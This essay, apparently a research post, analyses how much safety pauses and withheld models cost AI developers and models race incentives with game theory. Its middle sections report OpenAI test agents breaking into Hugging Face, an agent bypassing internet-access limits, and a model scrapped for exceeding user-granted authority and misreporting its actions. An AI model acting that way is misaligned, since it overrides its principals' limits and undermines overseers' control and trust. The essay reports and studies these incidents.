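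There are several possible explanations. thezvi mentions a dispute over data storage, a possible seasonal dip, and the Opus models that people disliked. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that OpenAI cut prices fivefold in July and that Anthropic cut Opus prices by 20 percent in September. On Vercel, a platform for software developers, open models' share of text traffic rose from 13 percent in April to more than half in August. But Anthropic still took nearly two-thirds of the spending there, so it seems to have kept most of the well-paid work.

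### OpenAI stops training and scraps a release

OpenAI went further than withholding a model and suspended some reinforcement learning for two weeks after its test agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Customers probably hardly noticed, since OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, according to *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (Ruberry, 2026).

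Later that month another agent got around limits on its internet access. OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that by 17 November OpenAI had "only recently" resumed training, with the models cut off from the internet.

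OpenAI also abandoned GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. It said the model wasn't good enough at staying within the authority a user had given it, or at telling the user what it had done. GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November, so customers got their upgrade roughly two and a half to seven weeks later than planned, and they still had GPT-6 Astra in the meantime. OpenAI also upgraded its cheaper model, Sol, to version 6.1 at its developer conference, according to Webtekno's *OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra ve GPT-6.2 Sol Modellerini ChatGPT ve Codex'e Getirdi*.

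The delay came at a bad time for OpenAI because Anthropic had released Opus 5.5 on 22 September. In thezvi's judgment, Opus 5.5 was clearly the best model available and would remain so at least until GPT-6.2 arrived. On this view, OpenAI was behind for about eight weeks.

There is little sign that customers left during those weeks. ChatGPT was growing quickly, although its more generous free service may explain this growth. In Ramp's data, the share of US businesses paying Anthropic rose by only one percentage point in October, and Anthropic's run rate had not jumped by the end of the month. Eight weeks may be too short for large customers to move much work.

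OpenAI doesn't seem to have fallen far behind technically either. It says its GPT-6.2 Astra beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long professional tasks, at less than a third of the cost (Rojas, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, 2026). It also says the new model beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on that test at about one-twentieth of the cost (InfoCity, *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol*, 2026). OpenAI released the model within about eight weeks of pausing, so it had presumably done much of the training beforehand. If so, the pause delayed whatever comes after GPT-6.2, and any lost sales would show up in 2027.

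OpenAI was seeking money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion in late September, according to Reuters' *OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation, Bloomberg News reports* (2026), but the figure had fallen to $1.25 trillion by mid-November. Anthropic's expected valuation fell further over the autumn. Investors pressed it to accept $1.5 trillion to $1.6 trillion instead of $2 trillion, citing volatile markets and too much exposure to AI, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Updates IPO Filing As Investors Push For Lower Valuation*. A sector-wide slump explains both declines better than a pause at one company.

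### Meta had less to lose

Mark Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). By mid-October, Meta had released a new model, Muse Wonder, which is probably the one he meant. Meta claims that Muse Wonder matches ChatGPT and Claude at coding and at financial and legal questions, and Business Standard's *Anthropic's Q3 revenue jumps to $16.8 billion ahead of planned IPO* treats it as a new competitor for Anthropic's investors to watch.

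The delay didn't keep Meta out of the market. But Meta's previous Muse model was about six months behind the frontier, and most people come across its assistant inside Instagram or WhatsApp without choosing it. Meta therefore had no lead to lose and few customers who would leave over a wait of several weeks. A leading AI company that sells mainly to programmers might have suffered more from the same delay.

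### The safety rule that customers wouldn't accept

The clearest evidence that safety measures can lose a developer business comes from Anthropic's data retention rule. In June, the company announced that it would keep all prompts and answers from its Mythos and Fable models for 30 days, to catch misuse that only becomes visible across many sessions and accounts. Many businesses, especially in regulated industries, were used to zero retention, meaning the supplier stores nothing. Anthropic knew they would object. Metz's *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* quotes a report in which the company wrote that the rule would "pose real risks to our business success (especially if competitors do not follow)".

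OpenAI didn't follow Anthropic's data retention rule, and announced a zero-retention option in August, according to Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*. Anthropic gave way on 1 September, less than three months after its rule began, following what Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Reportedly Rolls Back Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* describes as significant pushback from enterprise customers. It offered eligible Fable customers zero retention until a replacement was ready, according to TechRadar's *Fable enterprise user data won't be retained by Anthropic*.

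Anthropic began introducing the replacement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, on 23 November. Customers now keep the data for 30 days in their own cloud accounts and hold the encryption keys. Anthropic's software occasionally scans the data for signs of an attack and alerts both companies, but only the customer can read what triggered the alert. Anthropic developed the system with more than 100 customers and spent hundreds of hours on it, which suggests it took the threat to sales seriously. thezvi also notes that the prospectus discusses Fable's data retention problems.

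This was a small prisoner's dilemma. If both Anthropic and OpenAI had required 30-day storage, customers who wanted a frontier model would have had few alternatives. Because OpenAI didn't require it, Anthropic alone bore the commercial disadvantage of being careful. The new system reduces that disadvantage by keeping most of the monitoring while removing most of what customers disliked. But if an attacker works for the customer, the attacker's employer holds the evidence and Anthropic can't read it. Competition may weaken monitoring further, since OpenAI is already testing a system that would hide customers' prompts from OpenAI even while its models process them.

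### What Anthropic tells investors about safety

Anthropic warns that safety measures could slow its capability gains, and it tells investors that its success depends largely on continuing to develop the most advanced models, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026). Together, these statements imply that safety could reduce its revenue. The company regularly has to judge whether a model is safe enough to release, and NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports its warning that failing to manage safety risks could also damage its brand and finances.

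None of these warnings is quantified. Companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so a warning that safety "could" slow progress is weak evidence that it has. A prospectus is also meant to sell shares, which gives Anthropic a reason to claim that "the market will reward" safe AI. thezvi thinks the prospectus understates how much Anthropic would give up for safety, and reads it as ruling out a slowdown by Anthropic alone.

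Anthropic has lost one customer, the federal government, over limits on how its models can be used. In February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology after it refused to allow mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic warned the dispute could lead other customers to delay or forgo purchases. Yet its revenue run rate more than tripled between February and late May, and Claude gained consumers during the boycott of ChatGPT over OpenAI's own Pentagon deal. The refusal may have won Anthropic more business than it lost, but most of the new revenue came from companies, which may have wanted Claude mainly because it was good at programming.

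Much of this depends on whom a safety measure protects. A company that gives an agent access to its files wants the agent to stay within its authority, so OpenAI's reason for scrapping GPT-6.1 Astra was also a reason to think it would have been a worse product. Amodei means this kind of safety when he argues that enterprises want models they can control. But customers fought the 30-day storage rule, which reduced their own privacy and mostly protected other people from attacks.

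A delay to reduce the risk of catastrophe looks more like the storage rule, because the customer waits and nearly all of the benefit goes to other people. So even if the market rewards safety, it may not reward the kind of restraint that Amodei called for in September.

### Growth during a pause doesn't make it free

Anthropic's growth in the spring doesn't show that withholding Mythos Preview cost it nothing, because demand for AI was rising so fast that it could have hidden a very large loss. *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (Axios, 2026) quotes an AI consultant as saying that one client accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in a single month. If selling Mythos Preview to everyone would have lifted Anthropic's run rate to $55 billion by late May instead of $47 billion, the restriction cost it $8 billion a year in sales, even though its run rate had more than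 tripled since February.

A shortage of computers can also hide the cost of withholding a model, and the same pause could be much more expensive after the shortage ends. For example, a developer might be able to serve $1 billion of use a month while its customers want $1.3 billion. A better model would raise demand to $1.6 billion, but the developer has no machines to serve the extra work, so it loses little by holding the model back, apart from the chance to charge more for the same computing time. Once it has enough machines for $2 billion of use, withholding the model costs it $300 million a month. Anthropic was in roughly the first situation in the spring of 2026, when customer demand strained its supply of computers, and it was still paying extra for short-term capacity in the third quarter.

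In every episode, customers could also keep buying a model nearly as good from the same company. Anthropic sold Opus without Mythos, and OpenAI sold GPT-6 without GPT-6.1. These episodes don't show what would happen to a developer that sold only last year's models for a year while rivals released newer ones, because no developer has tried it.

Effects on revenue can also take a long time to appear. A bank that chooses OpenAI for a new project in July may spend very little on it until the project reaches all of its branches the following spring, and the loss would not show up in Anthropic's growth until then. A halt in training takes even longer to affect revenue, because customers notice nothing until the next model is late.

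The evidence could also exaggerate the commercial harm of holding back a model. OpenAI paused because its agents had caused security incidents, so if customers had left, the incidents, rather than the pause, might have driven them away. Anthropic's restraint in April, by contrast, makes holding back look less harmful than it would be for a struggling company, because a company can most easily withhold a model when it is already doing well.

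Even a small loss of sales can greatly reduce Anthropic's profit because many of its costs are fixed. If a pause had cut its third-quarter revenue by 5 percent without reducing its expenses, its operating loss of $567 million would have grown by about $850 million.

### A comparison that could measure the cost

To isolate the cost of a pause, researchers would need to compare two groups of customers that are alike except that only one lost access to a model. If Anthropic had cut off only foreign nationals in response to the government's order, its American customers would have kept Fable 5, and the difference between the two groups' spending would have been a good estimate of what losing it cost. Anthropic switched the model off for everyone, so researchers can't make that comparison.

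The storage rule offers a better opportunity. Hospitals and banks had strong reasons to avoid Fable while Anthropic stored their data, and many other firms had little reason to care. Researchers could compare how each group divided its AI spending before and after Anthropic relaxed the rule in September:

cost of the rule = (change in Anthropic's share among regulated firms) − (change in its share among other firms)

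Suppose that Anthropic's share of regulated firms' AI spending rose from 40 to 52 percent after September, while its share among other firms rose from 55 to 59 percent. Subtracting the second increase from the first suggests that the rule had been lowering Anthropic's share among regulated firms by about eight percentage points. Anything that affected both groups equally, such as the arrival of Opus 5.5, cancels out. The estimate assumes that both shares would otherwise have risen by the same amount, but regulated firms might have been adopting Claude faster anyway.

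The public evidence on these episodes is much cruder than this. thezvi and the investors cited in Business Standard explain Anthropic's slowdown or worry about what it means, but they don't separate the effect of restraint from the effects of prices, rivals and unpopular models. Fradkin's study of OpenRouter uses a closer method, but it covers launches, not pauses. Ramp sees what the same businesses pay each supplier every month, so it could probably make the comparison. If it followed those businesses for a year, it could also measure whether customers driven away by a pause come back.

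## How do short leads change the incentive to race?

A developer has a commercial reason to race only if the lead it hopes to win is worth more than racing costs. Rivals usually match a leading model in about three months, so a lot depends on what the leader still earns after that. A simple formula for the value of a lead is

*V* = *πL* + *φπ* / (*r* + *δ*)

Here *π* is the extra profit a developer makes each month while it is ahead, and *L* is the number of months it stays ahead. Once a rival has matched its model, the developer keeps a share *φ* of that extra profit, and that amount then shrinks by a fraction *δ* each month as customers leave or prices fall. The monthly discount rate, *r*, accounts for money being worth less the later it arrives. The term *πL* is the extra profit earned during the lead, and the other term is the present value of the extra profit earned afterwards. For simplicity,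 the formula ignores discounting during the lead.

The table compares two leads that each last two months and bring in an extra $100 million a month, with a discount rate of 1 percent a month.

| | Share kept once matched | Monthly decay | Earned while ahead | Earned afterwards | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fading lead | 10% | 10% | $200 million | $91 million | $291 million |
| Sticky lead | 80% | 2% | $200 million | $2,667 million | $2,867 million |

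If racing costs the developer $500 million in extra computing, hurried work and risk to its own business, only the sticky lead is worth racing for. The sticky lead would justify that cost even if rivals matched the model on the day it came out. The fading lead would have to last just over four months to justify it.

The real values are uncertain, but a little customer loyalty may be enough to make racing profitable. If the developer has a three-month lead and its profits decay by 4 percent a month, the rate at which businesses cancel in Ramp's data, it recovers its $500 million by keeping just 10 percent of its extra profit after a rival catches up. If falling prices raise the decay to 15 percent a month, it has to keep 32 percent. Short leads therefore weaken the incentive to race but may not eliminate it.

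### Changing the payoffs

In the original payoff table, each firm gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. The next table changes only the payoffs when one firm races and the other holds back.

| Change | Lone racer gets | Firm left behind gets | Best choice if the rival holds back | Best choice if the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (prisoner's dilemma) | 4 | 1 | Race | Race |
| Smaller prize (stag hunt) | 2.5 | 1 | Hold back | Race |
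| Smaller loss (chicken) | 4 | 2.5 | Race | Hold back |
| Smaller prize and smaller loss | 2.5 | 2.5 | Hold back | Hold back |

The dilemma becomes a stag hunt when the lone racer's payoff falls below the 3 it would get from mutual restraint. As *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026) explains, hunters in this game can catch a stag only together, but each can catch a hare alone. The outcome is stable if they both hunt the stag or if they both chase hares, so the result depends on trust. If Firm A thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*) and racing is worth 2.5*p* + 2(1 − *p*). Firm A should hold back only if *p* is above two-thirds.

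A smaller loss for the firm left behind isn't enough to make restraint the best choice, because a firm still does better by racing if its rival holds back. Restraint is better whatever the rival does only if a lone racer gets less than the 3 it would get if both held back, and the firm left behind gets more than the 2 it would get if both raced.

We can build similar payoffs from the value of a lead. We assume that each firm earns $3,000 million if both hold back, racing costs $500 million, and a lone racer takes the whole value of its lead from its rival. If both race, neither gets ahead.

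| Millions of dollars | Both hold back | Lone racer | Firm left behind | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fading lead | 3,000 | 2,791 | 2,709 | 2,500 |
| Sticky lead | 3,000 | 5,367 | 133 | 2,500 |

The sticky lead produces a prisoner's dilemma. With the fading lead, each firm does better by holding back, even against a rival that races.

The firms face a stag hunt when each would lose more by falling behind than it would gain by getting ahead. The lone racer might still gain only $291 million while its rival loses $800 million, perhaps because buyers stop testing the rival's models. The rival would then get $2,200 million, compared with $2,500 million if it had raced too. Each firm would race if it expected the other to, but not otherwise.

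If AI developers are in a stag hunt, they have no reason to cheat once they can verify each other's restraint, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma they would also need penalties. Anthropic's offer to pause if its rivals verifiably do the same is consistent with either game, because in both, mutual restraint is better for the firms than mutual racing.

The tables also assume that one firm's choice doesn't affect the other's. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the claim that the race to artificial general intelligence is a prisoner's dilemma, partly because racing makes opponents more likely to race. If Firm B would copy whatever Firm A does, Firm A is choosing between payoffs of 3 and 2, and should hold back.

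### A short delay and a slower pace

Short leads can also make it more expensive to stop racing. If customers pay mainly for the newest model, a developer has to win them, or at least their new projects, several times a year. It loses little by missing one round, but the losses become large if it misses every round.

If racing costs only $200 million, the fading lead brings a net gain of $91 million, which a developer loses by giving up the lead. A developer that could win one such lead every three months but gives them all up loses about $3.1 billion in present value.

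A slower developer also falls further behind over time. A hypothetical company earns $1 billion a month at the frontier and loses 4 percent of that, or $40 million a month, for each month it trails. If it delays one model by a month and catches up within three months, it loses at most $120 million. If it instead works at 80 percent of the frontier's pace, it loses $2.3 billion over two years and $9.2 billion over four.

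Anthropic's accounts give this argument some support, since its newest models bring in most of its revenue. Without those models, Anthropic would mainly have missed out on growth, and a developer that stops improving loses growth even if it keeps every existing customer.

Developers may have a much stronger incentive to avoid falling six months behind than to come first. A slow developer can copy the leaders, so the gap may stop growing. Meta, xAI and DeepSeek were all about six months behind in August 2026, despite very different budgets. But the best open-weight models trail the frontier by about the same amount, so a developer that settled six months behind would be selling something close to what anyone can download. Its profit might fall by far more than 4 percent for each month of delay.

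### Investors, staff and computers

The formula leaves out people who aren't customers but care who is ahead. A lead that lasts three months can bring in money, staff and computers that a developer keeps for years.

The simplest way a short lead can pay off is by raising a company's valuation when it sells shares. A company that sells $30 billion of shares at a valuation of $1 trillion gives up 3 percent of itself. At $900 billion, it gives up 3.33 percent, a difference worth about $3 billion. If having the best model raises the valuation from $900 billion to $1 trillion on the day of the sale, the company keeps that $3 billion even if a rival matches the model a week later.

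But investors may care more about what a company can build than what it has released. Soon after Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release, it raised $65 billion at a higher valuation than OpenAI's. A developer that delays a release can still show investors what its model can do, but it has nothing new to show them if it delays training.

Staff may respond similarly, since many researchers probably want to work on the best models. A developer that hires well while ahead could keep some of the benefit after rivals catch up. The benefit may not last long, because researchers change employers easily, and some may prefer a company willing to slow down.

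Computers are different because a developer often commits to paying for them years in advance. Suppliers must judge whether it will be able to pay, so a developer that seems to be winning can probably reserve more. Once signed, the contracts make each lead more valuable. Suppose the extra $100 million of monthly profit in the earlier example came from $200 million of sales that cost $100 million to serve. If the developer has already paid for the computers and would otherwise leave them idle, the extra sales add the full $200 million to its profit. The value of the fading lead doubles to $582 million, and racing for it becomes worthwhile.

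Commitments as large as Anthropic's add most to the incentive to race when computers are plentiful, because in a shortage a developer can keep its machines fully used without having the best model.

### Races with one prize

The idea that short leads weaken the incentive to race depends on the prize shrinking with the lead. Many formal models of races instead give a single lasting prize to whoever finishes first, however small the gap. In these models, a narrow gap between the competitors usually makes them race harder.

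*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) studies two firms competing for a patent of fixed value. If the patent isn't valuable enough to cover both firms' research costs and the follower can't jump ahead, a tiny head start ends the race. The follower knows the leader will outlast it, so it drops out immediately.

A follower keeps competing if it has some chance of overtaking the leader, either through a lucky breakthrough or through progress that the leader can't see in time. In the model with hidden progress, each firm can do nothing, take one step at a low cost or take two steps at a higher cost. Firms that are level near the finish both take two steps. A firm two or more steps behind gives up, and the leader then slows to one step. When the gap is one step, the follower either takes two steps or quits, and the leader sometimes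 takes two steps to stay ahead.

The leader sprints more often when the prize is larger. Suppose sprinting for one period costs 20, the leader has two steps left and the follower has three. The leader sprints a third of the time if the patent is worth 100, and three-quarters of the time if it is worth 200. AI developers resemble these closely matched firms, so we might expect them to race hard, but a model that rivals match in three months is a much smaller prize than a long patent.

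Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, add safety to this kind of contest. Each team chooses a level of precautions between 0 and 1, which is also the probability that its AI turns out safe. A team's score is its capability minus its precautions, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. There are no later rounds. If the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader chooses

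precautions = lead in capability / enmity, up to a maximum of 1

Enmity measures how bad it is for a team when another team succeeds, from 0 (it doesn't mind) to 1 (as bad as a disaster). Suppose the lead is 0.2 and enmity is 0.5. The leader then chooses precautions of 0.4, which give it a 40 percent chance of success if it wins. The leader's success would be worth 0.5 to the second team, so letting the leader win is worth 0.2. The second team could instead win by cutting its own precautions to just under 0.2, but a 20 percent chance of a success worth 1 is also worth 0.2, so it has no reason to do so. If the leader took any more precautions, the second team would do better by overtaking it.

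Halving the lead to 0.1 halves the leader's precautions and raises the chance of disaster from 60 to 80 percent. But if enmity were also only 0.1, the leader could be completely safe. Close competition is dangerous in this model only when losing matters. A market in which losers soon catch up is like one with low enmity, because they lose little by coming second.

In *To regulate or not*, developers earn something in every round and compete for a final prize. Each round is worth 4 and the prize is worth 10,000. If the race takes 100 rounds, the prize is worth an average of 100 per round, far more than the rounds themselves. That average falls to 0.01 if the race takes a million rounds.

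Careless developers take over in the short race unless their risk of disaster is high. If skipping precautions makes developers 1.5 times as fast, the group does better with precautions once the risk of disaster exceeds 33 percent, but careful developers win out only above 78 percent. In the long race, careful developers do better over a much wider range of risks. A market that developers have to win again every few months is more like the long race, as long as nobody expects any single win to be final.

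The experimental game discussed earlier also awards a prize at the end. According to *Humans Are More Diverse*, a careful company advances by 1 point per round and an unsafe one by 1.5, and the race lasts nine rounds on average. A company that is always careful therefore finishes about 4.5 points behind one that never is. Companies in the game cannot copy each other, so one that falls behind can catch up only by being less careful than its rival.

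In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, fear of falling behind helped push participants toward unsafe choices, beyond what their attitudes to risk could explain. But participants might have been calmer in a game where those who fell behind could easily catch up.

### Racing to escape a price war

*Competition and Innovation* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2005) builds its model around temporary leads. Two firms share a market, and the leader is never more than one step ahead, because the follower automatically learns the leader's older technology whenever the leader advances. The follower can close the remaining gap through research or copying. In the simplest version, being ahead instead of level is worth the leader's profit per period divided by the rate at which followers catch up. This is the formula for *V* with *φ* = 0, because none of the lead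 remains once the follower catches up.

Each of two level firms chooses a research rate of

√(*h*² + 2*Δπ*₁) − *h*

where *h* is the rate of copying and *π*₁ is the leader's profit. *Δ* measures how much of that profit a firm gains by getting ahead. It is 1 if level firms fight a price war and earn nothing, and 0.5 if they collude perfectly and share the leader's profit. The table sets the leader's profit at 0.5.

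| Research rate of each level firm | Slow copying (*h* = 0.1) | Faster copying (*h* = 0.5) | Very fast copying (*h* = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level firms collude | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.22 |
| Level firms fight a price war | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.41 |

Faster copying shortens leads and reduces research, as the formula for *V* would predict. But a price war increases research, because firms want to escape it. In this example, firms that face a price war and copying that is five times faster do about as much research as firms that collude and face slow copying.

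Commoditization therefore has two opposite effects on AI developers. It leaves a leader with less after rivals match its model, which lowers *φ*. It also means a developer level with its rivals earns very little, which raises *π*, the extra profit from getting ahead. Narayanan and Kapur similarly describe new models as a way out of a price war.

Aghion and colleagues tested their ideas on 311 British companies in 17 industries between 1973 and 1994, measuring innovation by patents weighted by how often later patents cited them. Innovation rose with competition up to a point and then fell. They argue that it fell because fierce competition discourages followers, who would face a price war if they caught up.

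Few of those industries were much like AI. In the model, the leader does no research because it can't get more than one step ahead, but OpenAI has repeatedly overtaken its own best AI model, perhaps to attract new customers or to get further ahead before rivals arrive. The model also leaves out the risk of disaster, so it can explain the incentive to innovate but not the reason for restraint.

### Recent models of AI races

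*Cooperating against Catastrophe* combines temporary leads with a disaster that would end both firms' profits. A firm's profit at any moment is

exp(*αA* − *βB*)

where *A* is its own capability and *B* is its rival's. The model's main examples use *α* = 2 and *β* = 1. If one firm then improves by 0.1, its profit rises by 22 percent and its rival's falls by about 10 percent. If the rival makes the same improvement, the lead disappears, but both firms earn about 11 percent more than at the start. The lead was temporary, while the better product has lasting value.

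Firms can have a reason to race even if no lead lasts. In the model, safety advances at a fixed speed, and firms can either keep pace with it or develop as fast as possible. In one example, safety advances at half the maximum development speed and the discount rate is 3. If there were no risk of disaster, racing forever would then be worth 25 percent more to each firm than keeping pace with safety forever.

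Enough risk reverses this. With those numbers, the outcome depends on the effective hazard, a measure of how much the risk lowers the value of racing. Below 0.5, racing is stable and permanent pacing is not. Between 0.5 and 1, both are stable, much as in a stag hunt. Above 1, a firm gains by slowing down at least briefly even if its rival always races, so universal racing is no longer stable. The general cutoffs are (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) and (1 − *g*)*α*, where *g* is the speed of safety progress. The more a firm's profit rises with its own capability, the higher the risk must be for pacing to be stable.

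In one example, a firm with a small lead briefly slows to keep pace with safety until its rival catches up, then races again. The rival races throughout. Slowing lowers the firm's value by 1.5 percent, from 0.3448 to 0.3396. A firm interested only in profit would still not slow down, but one with even a modest commitment to safety might accept the loss.

An agreement to pace development is harder to sustain when firms can hide their best models, because a firm that cheats may build a large lead before its rival notices. A long delay between finishing a model and releasing it would therefore make the agreement harder to keep. Public models that rivals can test and match quickly might make it easier.

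Other recent models explicitly include how much the loser keeps. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reduces the leader's reward by the follower's share of the market, but predicts that this share will be close to zero. Suppose a new system is worth 1,000, costs 300 to build and has a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster, in which case its developer earns nothing from it and loses a further 1,000. A leader that keeps the whole market has an expected gain of 300. If the follower takes half, the leader has an expected loss of 100. The evidence on current AI models gives little support to a follower's share near zero, though it can't rule one out for a much more powerful system.

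*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) is about countries competing to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. A country gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − *W* if it loses safely, so *W* is the size of the winner's advantage. A country that races is safe with probability 0.85. Take two evenly matched countries, and suppose that racing alone raises a country's chance of winning from 50 to 73 percent. If only the winner's system can cause a disaster, and a disaster is worth nothing to either country, the result depends on *W* as follows:

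| Winner's advantage (*W*) | Best choice for each country |
|---|---|
| Below 0.21 | Pause, whatever the rival does |
| 0.21 to 0.47 | Do the same as the rival |
| Above 0.47 | Race, whatever the rival does |

As the winner's advantage shrinks, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt and then disappears.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three developers competing for a commercial prize and varies how much a head start matters. Each developer decides how much of its computing to spend on making AI more capable, during a period when AI already automates much of the engineering behind new models. Arriving earlier improves a developer's odds of winning the prize but doesn't guarantee it. In the baseline, a developer a year ahead of two level rivals wins 55 percent of the time, and one three months ahead wins about 39 percent, compared with 33 percent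 if all three are level.

| How much a head start matters | Share of computing spent on capability | Length of the period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice the baseline | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Baseline | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Half the baseline | 8% | 29.4 months | 49% |
| Not at all | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |

Halving the prize's share of what the developers have at stake would have the same effect as halving the importance of a head start, because both reduce what a developer gains by arriving a month earlier. The developers race hard in the baseline partly because each ignores most of the risk it imposes on the others. With three developers, each counts only a third of the danger its speed adds but gets the full improvement in its odds of winning.

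These numbers illustrate the mechanism and are not forecasts. Gan assumed that racing developers spend half their computing on capability, then worked out how much a head start would have to matter for that to happen. The model therefore can't establish that commercial prizes drive real developers. The 75 percent risk comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The payoff also leaves out what developers earn from customers along the way, which is most of the value of a fading lead.

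Gan also considers the extreme case in which every developer publishes its findings immediately, so nobody can get ahead. Each developer's research then adds to a danger that it shares in full, and the developers slow to the pace that is best for them as a group. This stretches the period to 69 months and cuts the probability of catastrophe to 6 percent. Real publication would achieve less, since developers publish late, keep some research private and can't stop foreign rivals from reading the rest.

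## Could AI that does AI research turn a short lead into a lasting one?

The three-month leads of recent years come from a period when people did most AI research. A better model brought in customers but did fairly little to help its developer build the next one. Models now help more with that work. If the best model is also the best research assistant, its developer could improve faster than its rivals and widen its lead, and the speed with which rivals caught up in the past would be a poor guide to the future.

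The extreme case is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their own successors without people directing each step. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls this stage "closing the loop" and places it at an unknown future date. By 2026, Anthropic had reached the stage before it, in which agents run code themselves and delegate hours of work to other agents.

### How a small gap can grow

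Suppose two developers both double their models' capability every four months, and one is three months ahead. (Capability could be the length of task a model can complete.) The leader is then 2^(3/4), or 1.68, times as capable as the follower. The ratio stays at 1.68 as long as both keep that pace.

Now suppose that better AI speeds up research, so that the growth rate rises in proportion to capability:

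d*A*/d*t* = *kA*²

Here *A* is capability and *k* sets the speed of research. A developer that starts at *A*₀ reaches *A*₀ / (1 − *kA*₀*t*) after *t* months. The table uses *k* = 1/12 per month.

| Month | Follower | Leader | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.68 | 1.68 |
| 3 | 1.33 | 2.90 | 2.17 |
| 6 | 2.00 | 10.5 | 5.25 |
| 7 | 2.40 | 84 | 35 |

In the equation, the leader's capability becomes infinite shortly after month 7. That is impossible, so the equation can only describe a limited period before something slows the growth.

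The lead stays the same length in months. The follower takes 4.9 months to reach the leader's starting level of 1.68, and it reaches 10.5 with the same 4.9-month delay. The delay is more than three months because growth starts out slower in this example. Both developers' capability follows the same equation, so the follower repeats the leader's path after a fixed delay. The capability gap widens only because growth speeds up.

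Faster research gives the leader a much larger advantage during the months before a rival matches a particular model, but it doesn't by itself make that period longer. The advantage becomes durable only if the leader uses those months to get something that outlasts them, such as long contracts, most of the available chips, or customers who can no longer leave.

### What holds the gap down

Research usually gets harder as the easy ideas run out. We can represent this by replacing *A*² with *A*ᵖ, which makes the growth rate *kA*ᵖ⁻¹. If *p* is 2, doubling capability doubles the growth rate. If *p* is 1.5, doubling capability raises it by 41 percent, and if *p* is 1, the growth rate never changes. If *p* is below 1, the growth rate falls as capability rises, and the ratio shrinks.

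A shortage of computers can also limit growth, because an AI may generate more experiments than its developer has machines to run. Suppose capability above 2 adds nothing to the growth rate. The leader reaches this limit after about a month and the follower after six. After that, both grow at the same steady rate, and the ratio stays at 2.25.

Leaked methods help the follower directly. If the follower can reproduce whatever the leader had three months ago, the ratio after six months is 3.6 instead of 5.25. Epoch AI thinks a follower needs roughly three months to train a model with a method it already understands. If the follower cut that delay to one month, the ratio would fall to 1.9.

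| Assumption | Leader's capability relative to follower's after six months |
|---|---|
| *p* = 2, no other limits | 5.25 |
| *p* = 2, follower copies with a three-month delay | 3.6 |
| *p* = 2, computers limit growth above a capability of 2 | 2.25 |
| *p* = 1.5 | 2.1 |
| *p* = 2, follower copies with a one-month delay | 1.9 |
| *p* = 1.2 | 1.8 |
| *p* = 1 | 1.68 |
| *p* = 0.5 | 1.5 |

The gap therefore depends heavily on assumptions that nobody can yet determine precisely. A follower can also use the leader's public model for its own research, as far as the terms of service allow, so the feedback favors the leader only to the extent that its internal models are better than the ones anyone can buy.

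### A year of faster research at Anthropic

The best evidence on research feedback comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent 11 weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. It plotted the scores of the company's models, including unreleased ones, on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall range is wider, from 1.3 to 3.

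METR thinks faster growth in training compute can't explain the acceleration. A hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough might have started it, but METR doubts that any of them could have sustained it for so long. According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration.

The result surprised several people who follow the subject closely. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi writes that AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

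Even so, the feedback appears much weaker than in the squared equation. If Anthropic's models were doubling in capability every four months at the old pace, then at 1.9 times that pace their capability would have risen about 52-fold in a year. A growth rate that rises 1.9-fold while capability rises 52-fold implies a *p* of about 1.2, even if AI caused all of the acceleration. At that value, a ratio of 1.68 grows only to about 1.8 in six months.

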